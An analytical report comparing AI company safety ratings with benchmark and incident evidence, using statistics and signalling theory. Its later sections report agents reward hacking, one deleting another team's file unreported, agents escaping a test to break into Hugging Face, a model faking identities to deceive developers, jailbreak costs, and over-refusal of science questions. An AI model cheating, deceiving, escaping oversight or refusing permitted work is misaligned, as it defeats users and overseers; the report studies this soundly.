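These marks are low partly because the standard is deliberately high. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, and Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as something to aim for, rather than a summary of what AI companies can already do. A score of 34% therefore isn't comparable to 34% on a school exam.

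The ranking also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point because of risk governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Averaging only the other three dimensions gives OpenAI about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. A reader who cares most about identifying and measuring risks, rather than about clear lines of authority, therefore has grounds to rank OpenAI first.

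A company can challenge SaferAI's ratings more precisely than the panel's, because SaferAI published a score, supporting quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. However, the scores were not produced independently. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed the results and the team discussed differences until few remained. Reviewers who can see an existing score may be inclined to accept it, so this agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than the 89.4% agreement that Wan and colleagues reported for the transparency index, where two people scored each item independently.

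The main limit of SaferAI's method is that it checks whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive but said that Meta had set its trigger for safeguards too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of flaw. A company can earn credit for defining a threshold even if a dangerous model would fall below it.

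Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks it scored, that of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Expert help may well have improved its framework, but we can't tell from the score whether the framework is better in general or just closer to SaferAI's idea of a good one.

The scores are also dated, because they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic has since replaced it with one that relaxes its promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

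### Measuring agreement

Raters who use different scales can still agree about the order of companies. Spearman's rank correlation, usually written as the Greek letter ρ (rho), measures this. Each rater's scores become ranks, and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. For n companies without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that knowing one order barely helps you predict the other.

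The ranks below cover only the eight companies that appear in both the Safety Index and the 2025 transparency index. They leave out Z.ai, which isn't in the transparency index, and five companies, including IBM, that aren't in the Safety Index.

| Company | Safety score | Safety rank | Transparency score | Transparency rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
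| Google DeepMind (Google) | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 |

The values of d² add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108 ÷ 504, or about 0.79. That looks like strong agreement. If the two orders were unrelated, a value this high would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred tries.

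Most of the agreement, however, is about which three companies belong at the top. When only the other five are ranked, the squared rank differences sum to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96 ÷ 120 = 0.2. About 39% of random orders would agree at least as closely.

If two raters agreed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the best three companies, but ordered those three and the other five at random within each group, their correlation across all eight companies would average 0.71. The actual figure of 0.79 is only slightly higher. The two indices therefore support a claim like "these three companies do better than the other five", but offer little support for a detailed ranking.

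With so few companies, a single company can also change the result. DeepSeek is fourth on transparency but seventh on safety, and without it, the correlation among the other four lower-ranked companies rises from 0.2 to 0.8. DeepSeek's two ranks differ mostly because the rankings measure different things. It publishes a lot about how its models work, which earns transparency points, but it has no safety framework for the panel to grade.

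SaferAI's scores and the panel's grades for safety frameworks seem to agree even more closely. Five companies have both ratings for a published framework.

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Panel's grade for frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

SaferAI and the panel rank the companies in the same order except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, so the rank correlation (ρ) is 0.9. But rank correlation ignores how high the scores are. Anthropic comes first in both, with a score of 34% from SaferAI, which looks like a clear failure, and a B- from the panel, which looks like a respectable pass. Someone converting these ratings to "high", "medium" or "low" would get different words from each.

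Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference over Meta and Google DeepMind to wording. Meta's framework describes threats and later monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which scored companies on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company with good research but noncommittal wording in its framework could easily do better on AI Lab Watch's test than on SaferAI's.

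### The same problem in corporate sustainability

Investors have dealt with conflicting ratings for much longer. Several agencies sell ESG ratings, which assess how well companies manage environmental, social and governance issues. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014.

The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. (MIT Sloan gives an average of 0.61, from an earlier version of the study with five agencies.) Governance had the lowest average, 0.30, though it might seem the easiest to assess from documents. Berg and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters, and got 0.55. By the usual rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, and a value below 0.667 is too low for even tentative conclusions.

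Credit ratings, by comparison, correlate at 99%. They predict a specific event, a borrower's failure to repay, and agencies can work from standardised accounts. "Safety" is more like sustainability, because raters have to decide what the word covers before they can measure it, and companies choose much of what they report.

Berg and colleagues then asked why the agencies disagreed. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, worked out how each agency combined them, and divided the disagreement into three parts.

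| Source of disagreement | Share | What it would look like in AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One rater checks whether a whistleblowing policy is public, and another looks at how the company has treated whistleblowers |
| Scope | 38% | One rater includes military work and another leaves it out |
| Weight | 6% | Two raters cover the same topics but count research and governance differently |

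The small share for weights is surprising, since arguments about ratings often focus on them. If every agency had used the same weights, they would have disagreed almost as much. Nobody has done the same calculation for AI safety ratings, and SaferAI's close scores for Anthropic and OpenAI show that weights can change which company ranks higher. But whistleblowing shows how raters can also reach different results on the same topic by looking at different evidence. Meta's policy scores reasonably well on paper, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone criticising it. A rater who read only the policy would have given Meta a better rating.

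Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. An agency that rated a company well in one category tended to rate it well in others, even after the researchers allowed for the company and the category. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. It could easily occur in the AI Safety Index, where reviewers know which company they are grading and may grade it in several domains. Anthropic leads in five of six domains, which could reflect a halo effect, consistently better practices or some of each. Reputation didn't decide everything, since the panel gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety. Measuring the halo effect would require each reviewer's grades.

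AI raters agree with each other more than ESG agencies do, partly because the companies they grade are easier to tell apart. Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, is about 0.84 for the eight companies in both AI indices, while Berg and colleagues found 0.54 for ESG agencies. The AI sample runs from Anthropic to companies with almost no published safety work, and raters can easily agree on such large differences. The ESG sample contains hundreds of fairly similar companies, which are much harder to tell apart. Its average scores were higher than those of the agencies' full lists, which suggests that some of the weakest companies had dropped out.

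### When agreement counts as evidence

Supporters of ratings can reasonably argue that a result is more likely to be right when different raters agree on it, because they make different mistakes. Anthropic comes first in the Safety Index and in SaferAI's scores, and it leads on transparency among the eight companies that both indices cover. On this view, the three results together are better evidence than any one of them alone.

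The argument works if the raters are independent. Suppose two raters each have a 70% chance of correctly saying which of two companies is safer. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. So when they agree, they will be right in 49 cases out of 58, or 84%, compared with 70% for a single rater.

The more two raters rely on the same source, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. If the second rater simply copies the first, they will always agree but still be right only 70% of the time. If a shared source gives both the same answer in half of all cases and they judge the rest independently, they will be right about 75% of the times they agree.

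Organizations that rate AI companies share much of their material. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. The 0.9 correlation between the two organizations' ratings therefore partly reflects this overlap. If SaferAI overlooked a weakness in a policy, the institute's reviewers could easily have overlooked it too.

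Separate teams produce the safety and transparency indices, but the two indices measure some of the same things. At least seven of the Safety Index's 37 indicators have close counterparts among the transparency index's 100, including those on system prompts, whistleblowing policies, rewards for finding flaws and outside testing before release. A company that publishes its whistleblowing policy scores higher on both, so some of the correlation would exist even if safety and transparency were otherwise unrelated. Stanford CRFM, which publishes the transparency index, also produces two of the benchmarks that the Safety Index uses.

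Both indices also depend mainly on what companies disclose, so they can agree and both be wrong. They would give a low score to a company that had excellent safeguards but told nobody about them, and could give too high a score to one with weak safeguards and a skilled documentation team. Their agreement about Anthropic is good evidence that it has published more about safety than most of its rivals, but weaker evidence that its models are safer.

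Ratings can be useful even when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores are noisy but contain a useful signal, especially about how they relate to stock returns. They opposed making every agency follow one standard, because this would lock in an imperfect measure, make ratings easier for companies to manipulate and discourage better methods. If all AI raters adopted SaferAI's criteria, their ratings would correlate much more strongly, but no one would learn more about the companies.

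Agreement between raters is most informative when they have used different evidence. Benchmark results help because someone can test a model without relying on its maker's description of it. Alibaba has no published safety framework and scored 26 out of 100 for transparency, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found its benchmark results "stronger than expected" and gave it a better grade for current harms than they gave Meta. Raters using only company documents would have had little reason to expect that.

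## Whether ratings match what companies and models do

If ratings of companies' safety are valid, a highly rated company should keep more of its promises than a poorly rated one, and its models should be harder to misuse and less likely to misbehave. Researchers have checked both promises and models. The results on models are more informative because they don't depend on what the company says about itself.

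### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect model weights and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they kept these commitments.

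*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

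A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, which is different from a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could have kept the other seven and told nobody. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies got nothing. A company that described its defences in full would be helping thieves, and some of the companies hardly develop models of their own, so they have few weights to steal. (The study's results section gives the average as 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.)

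Some points were easy to get. Twelve of the 16 companies met the indicator "advance AI safety research". Anthropic met it by describing its research directions, such as mechanistic interpretability. Adobe did not meet it because its research was about fairness, which Wang and colleagues don't count as safety research. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Four of Anthropic's 24 points were for labelling AI-made sound and images, and it got them by default because it made no models that produce either.

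The scoring was therefore lenient about the quality of companies' actions and harsh about silence. It was also less consistent than the transparency index's scoring. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on only 75.6% of the decisions. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments, since it is hard to say how much "protecting children" is enough.

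Companies sometimes rated themselves more generously on the same commitments than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they counted only information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its rewards programme for people who report security flaws, but hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Neither company was necessarily dishonest, because the commitments didn't define what would satisfy them.

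Four companies appear both in this study and in the Future of Life Institute's index. The index's expert panel ranked them in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta. The White House scores put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by a single indicator but otherwise give the same order. This seems to offer some support for the panel's grades, but the study is a limited test of conduct because Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had released themselves, leaving out leaks and news reports. For example, OpenAI could not lose points over reports that it had denied its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

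The scores measure more than a general habit of publishing, because a company can disclose a lot about how it builds a model while saying little about how it protects it. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on Stanford's transparency index in 2025 but 53% here, the lowest of the six companies that both studies cover. It scored zero for red-teaming, protecting weights and rewarding people who report flaws.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 would get the same points as one that started because of the White House.

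### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all did this with their pledges to pause, so any score for kept promises is easy to misread. Someone who checked Meta's conduct against the policy in force at the time could find full compliance before and after the change, even though the company had allowed itself to do what it once ruled out.

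Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the written policies, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's still provide for a halt or delay in some circumstances.

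Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone could be counterproductive. But a pledge that lapses when rivals misbehave will lapse exactly when it is needed, since rivals nearly always do something that could justify dropping it. The strength of the defence depends largely on whether a pause by one company would lead others to slow down, and no company has yet tried a long pause. Companies and their critics disagree less about a joint pause. David Krueger, another of the institute's reviewers and a severe critic of the companies, welcomed recent gestures by their chief executives towards coordinating one.

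The companies' actions since then haven't simply followed the weaker wording of their pledges. As Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving results, to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. These are the companies' own reports, and slowing one kind of training is much less than a pause. But a rater who had looked only at the change in the pledges would probably have predicted no slowdown.

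Military work is a clearer case of changed conduct. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military use of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships. A ban on military use is always in force, so dropping one immediately affects what the company sells and to whom, whereas a pledge to pause may never take effect because the company may never build a model that triggers it.

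### What it costs to break a model's safeguards

Tests of models avoid most of these difficulties because the tester sees what the model does. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

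FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro at an estimated cost of less than $300 each. For Grok, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area tested, and $24 was enough in its weakest area. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one the same way would cost more than $14,000.

The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's methods. They aren't market prices, and they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it warns that a model with no known universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

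The result fits the panel's ranking, which puts Anthropic and OpenAI above Google DeepMind and xAI. But with only four companies, a random ranking would put the same two on top one time in six. The gaps between companies match less well than the order. The panel scored Google DeepMind much closer to OpenAI than to xAI, but here its model's result was closer to xAI's. The panel gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C grade, so anyone relying on the grades would have badly misjudged the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test.

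Google DeepMind's self-rating is an even poorer guide. The company was the only one to tell the institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, yet its model was far easier to break than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Its answer could still be true if the framework doesn't require strong safeguards.

F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap, security is not* (2026) also assesses two of the four models. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 entered the model ranking of F5, which sells security products, at the top for security, and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. F5 and the other tester therefore agree about these two models, though they used different methods.

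### What a refusal score leaves out

FAR.AI's figures give a model no credit for answering harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would have done very well. Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index on 1 December 2026, in *Toward a safer future* (2026), to try to correct for this. It tests each model with harmful requests and harmless requests on related subjects. A model's score is an average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight given to refusals.

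The index draws on five sets of tests. Four are public, and Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to see whether refusals hold up when a user tries common tricks. The tests focus on harms that almost everyone condemns and that industry partners considered most worrying. They leave out bias, manipulation and political slant, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Flattery, deception and the malicious use of software tools are listed for later versions.

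Excessive refusal can be a serious problem for users. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the testing company Vals AI let an older Claude model answer whatever Fable refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Its average over all of Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. A biology teacher could reasonably rate these safeguards "low", while a buyer worried about biological weapons could reasonably rate them "high".

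The rules for testing also affect how open models compare with closed ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the companies' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open models on its own computers without separate safety filters. Mistral made a related complaint to Axios about the Future of Life Institute's index, saying it penalises open models even though businesses that download them can build in the controls they need. Criminals can download the same models and leave those controls out. Testing without filters shows what a criminal would get, but it reveals little about the product a bank might build from the same weights.

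Even a perfect refusal score would cover only a small part of what people mean by a safe company. It applies to the product customers use, but some of the greatest risks arise inside the company, for example when staff use a new model before outsiders have tested it. It also applies only while the safeguards stay in place, so someone who stole a closed model's weights could run it without the filters that earned it a good score. In the study by Wang and colleagues, weight protection was the commitment on which companies had the least to show. Refusal tests also use only harmful requests, so they can't detect a model that accepts a harmless job and does it in a harmful way.

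### Agents that cheat on ordinary work

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, covers some of that last danger in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from 17 benchmarks, with separate reports on 78 models. The tracker launched at the start of December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests themselves and keep the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

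*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures reward hacking, which is when an agent gets credit for a task without properly doing it. Agents face 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in file storage shared by several teams of programmers. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The request was not harmful, so the agent had no reason to refuse it.

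OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and the Chinese company Moonshot also had some of the highest rates.

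The gap between the two leading companies is less impressive than it looks. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Claude's 4.1% could come from cheating concentrated in one scenario or from rare cheating across many, and GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 3.3 points is smaller than the 4 points a single scenario can add. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% can't be explained by a few scenarios, because an agent must cheat at least some of the time in 16 or more of them to score that high.

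Google DeepMind's models also differ from one another. According to Gray Swan, the newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, more than twice as often. The company has a single grade for safety, so a customer can't use it to choose between the two models.

Anthropic research published in August 2026, cited by InternetUA, found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is a reason to treat a high rate of cheating on office tasks as a warning about the model in general.

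Leading models with low rates on this benchmark may still be dishonest under pressure. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and watched for banned shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* quotes the institute's conclusion: "Every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat." When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

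The two findings are compatible. The institute reported whether a model ever tried to cheat, while Gray Swan measured how often. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in 200. But this difference probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because The Next Web describes the shortcuts in the British tests as routine. Difficult hacking challenges probably also lead to more cheating than ordinary office work does. A buyer who wants to know how an agent will behave needs results from tasks like their own.

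Some of the worst publicly known incidents involved the two companies with the best grades. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported further cases from tests in Britain, where the testers had switched off some safeguards and given the models internet access. The researchers weren't sure to what extent the agents in those tests understood that their actions were real.

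The expert panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, so its grades don't reflect these events. The events are a reason to be less confident that a C+ or a C means a company has its models under control, but a much weaker reason to rank OpenAI and Anthropic below their rivals. Testers study these two companies' models closely, and similar behavior by models that nobody examines would go unrecorded. A model also has to be very capable to break out of a test.

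### Where the orders match

The table shows the panel's scores beside the three other kinds of evidence for the four companies that have most of that evidence. The models differ between columns because each tester used those available at the time.

| Company | Expert panel, out of 4 | White House commitments | Cost of a universal jailbreak | Runs in which agents cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80% | None found, over $14,000 | 4.1% |
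| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83% | None found, over $14,000 | 0.8% to 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 77% | Under $300 | 8.0% to 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Did not sign | $58 | 50.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank in the top two in every column. The last two columns don't depend on what the companies published, so they support this part of the panel's ranking with evidence from outside the documents the panel mostly read. This is the strongest evidence that the expert grades reflect the models themselves as well as the companies' documents.

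The order of the top two companies lacks similar support. The panel put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 0.38 points, but OpenAI is slightly ahead on the White House commitments and on cheating, and FAR.AI could not rank one above the other. F5's security ranking, however, put a Claude model first. These differences are small, and the tests probably don't show which of the two companies has the safer models.

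The panel and the tests differ most on Google DeepMind. The panel gave it a C, the third-best grade, which suggests it is not far behind the leaders. But in tests of safeguards and cheating, some of its models did about as badly as xAI's, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok 4.7. Part of the reason for the difference is that the panel also graded governance, research and information sharing, on which Google DeepMind does much better than xAI. These may matter more in the long run than one model's faults, but they don't help someone who has to choose a model this month.

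Even the test results require care to compare, because the tests measure different things. On Gray Swan's benchmark for chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. FAR.AI reported that an earlier OpenAI model "held", but FAR.AI was looking for a method that works on most requests in an area, so a safeguard can pass its test and still fail occasionally.

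Small failure rates also grow with persistence. If each attempt has probability p of success and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, a success rate of 1.4% per attempt gives about a 51% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 5.7% gives about a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may notice the pattern and close the account. Still, a 1.4% rate doesn't show that a safeguard will almost always stop someone who keeps trying. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a group of models and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%.

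### Are safety tests measuring ability?

The leading companies on these tests also make some of the most capable models, so the tests may partly measure capability. A model that knows more facts will do better on a test of truthful answers, even if its developer did nothing to make it more honest. In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

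Safety and capability scores could rise together even if a benchmark measured safety perfectly, because the richest companies can afford both the best models and the largest safety teams. A strong correlation between the two therefore doesn't show what the benchmark measures. Looking for models that are strong on one and weak on the other is more informative, because there should be hardly any if the benchmark measures only capability.

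F5 reported in August 2026 that open models were catching up with closed ones in capability, while the gap in security stayed the same. If security were a by-product of capability, both gaps should have narrowed. Artificial Analysis charts its safety scores and refusal rates against its measure of general intelligence, so readers can look for other models whose safety doesn't match their capability.

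Some dangers get worse as models improve, which is the opposite of the pattern in the 2024 paper. A model that is better at chemistry can help someone do more harm if its safeguards fail, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. A more capable model can therefore score better on refusals while each remaining failure does more harm. The percentages in the table don't account for how much harm a failure could do.

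A company can also train a model to do well on the tests. Cotra argues that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has taught the model to game them. Gray Swan's private questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but they can't stop a developer from training on scenarios that resemble the published examples. If GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats because it has practised on similar tasks, it should cheat more often when testers give it unfamiliar ones. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is a reason to test this with tasks the developers could not have seen.

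## The incentives of companies and of those who rate them

Companies that train their models to do well on safety tests do so because people will read the results. Customers, job candidates, investors, regulators and courts read what companies say about safety, and they want different things from it.

### Who reads a safety claim

Customers see safety claims mainly in sales pitches. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". As support, OpenAI cited its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

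Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). For example, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Both results could be right because the two tests differ, but the sales page included only the favorable one.

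Job candidates and employees can reward a company by working there and punish it by leaving. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with his staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked this to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. Employees are hard to fool because they can see whether a safety team gets its chips, but candidates know little more than other outsiders.

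Investors want growth, and Jackson saw signs that they were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Investors also have reason to fear an accident large enough to ruin the company, but delaying a product reduces this year's revenue, while the accident may never happen.

Regulators can respond to a worrying disclosure by restricting the product. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026 that its Mythos system had found thousands of unknown software flaws, at costs as low as $50 a run. The US Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, citing national security. The government may have acted on its own evidence, but a rival could easily conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

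Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide. In such a case, a published test in which a model handled suicidal users badly could help the family prove that the company knew of the danger, or help the company prove that it had warned people. Lawyers can't be sure which side a result would help, so they have a reason to advise companies to disclose less. Penalties for false statements don't remove that reason, because a company can also avoid them by publishing nothing.

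### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the reader can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how much such a message can convey depends on how closely the interests of the sender and the reader match.

Suppose a company's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A customer wants their trust in the company to match that number, while the company wants that trust to be 0.1 higher. Each is worse off the further the customer's trust is from the level they want. If the customer believed exact figures, a company at 0.5 would report 0.6, so the customer can't keep believing exact figures.

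A rating scale with only two words can work. Companies below 0.3 say "low", and customers give them the average level of trust for that range, 0.15. Companies above 0.3 say "high" and get 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no company gains by using the wrong word. But if companies want 0.25 or more of undeserved trust, they all say "high", and customers learn nothing from it.

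A company competing for a hospital's business probably wants the hospital to trust it far more than it deserves, so its description of itself as "highly safe" is close to useless as evidence. The same company's warning that its model makes mistakes with drug doses is much more believable, even though it is just as easy to make, because the company and the hospital both want to avoid a dosing disaster.

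### Costly signals

A company can make its claims more credible by doing something that would be too expensive for a company that didn't mean them. This idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which argued that a degree can show employers that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get.

Suppose two AI companies, one careful and one careless, would each win $100 million in contracts if customers thought it was careful. Either can say it is careful for free. It can also let outsiders test its model and delay the release until it has fixed whatever they find. The testing and delay would cost the careful company $40 million, because its model has few faults, and the careless one $150 million.

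| What the company does to be believed | Careful company's gain | Careless company's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Says that it is careful | $100 million | $100 million |
| Submits to testing and fixes the faults | $60 million | −$50 million |

Only the careful company will choose the testing, so customers can trust a company that does. If the contracts were worth $200 million, the careless company would gain $50 million by submitting too, and customers could no longer tell the two apart. However expensive the testing is, it distinguishes the companies only if it costs the careless one more.

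OpenAI's new monitoring of its models is a good example of an expensive safety measure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead at about 20%, which is a lot for a company short of chips. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, so even a company that cared only about its own liability might have adopted the monitoring.

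Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model was a clearer signal, because the company gave up a contract rather than allow the model to be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company indifferent to those uses would have had little reason to refuse, except to keep the goodwill of its staff and some customers. Still, the refusal is evidence only about those two uses. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model.

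### The paper that angered OpenAI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and described four kinds of cost. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break. It can sink money into something at the start, such as testing facilities. It can take on a cost that it pays over time, such as years of outside verification. Or it can spend money up front that it may later earn back, for example on research into more interpretable models.

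Tying hands, which means making a public pledge that is hard to back out of, has turned out to be the weakest of these signals for AI companies. Several loosened their pledges to pause development without any obvious penalty.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They gave OpenAI credit for the system card it published with GPT-4, but thought the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it by pushing other companies to rush out products. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor released something similar, which they saw as a costly signal of restraint because the company gave up revenue and early users.

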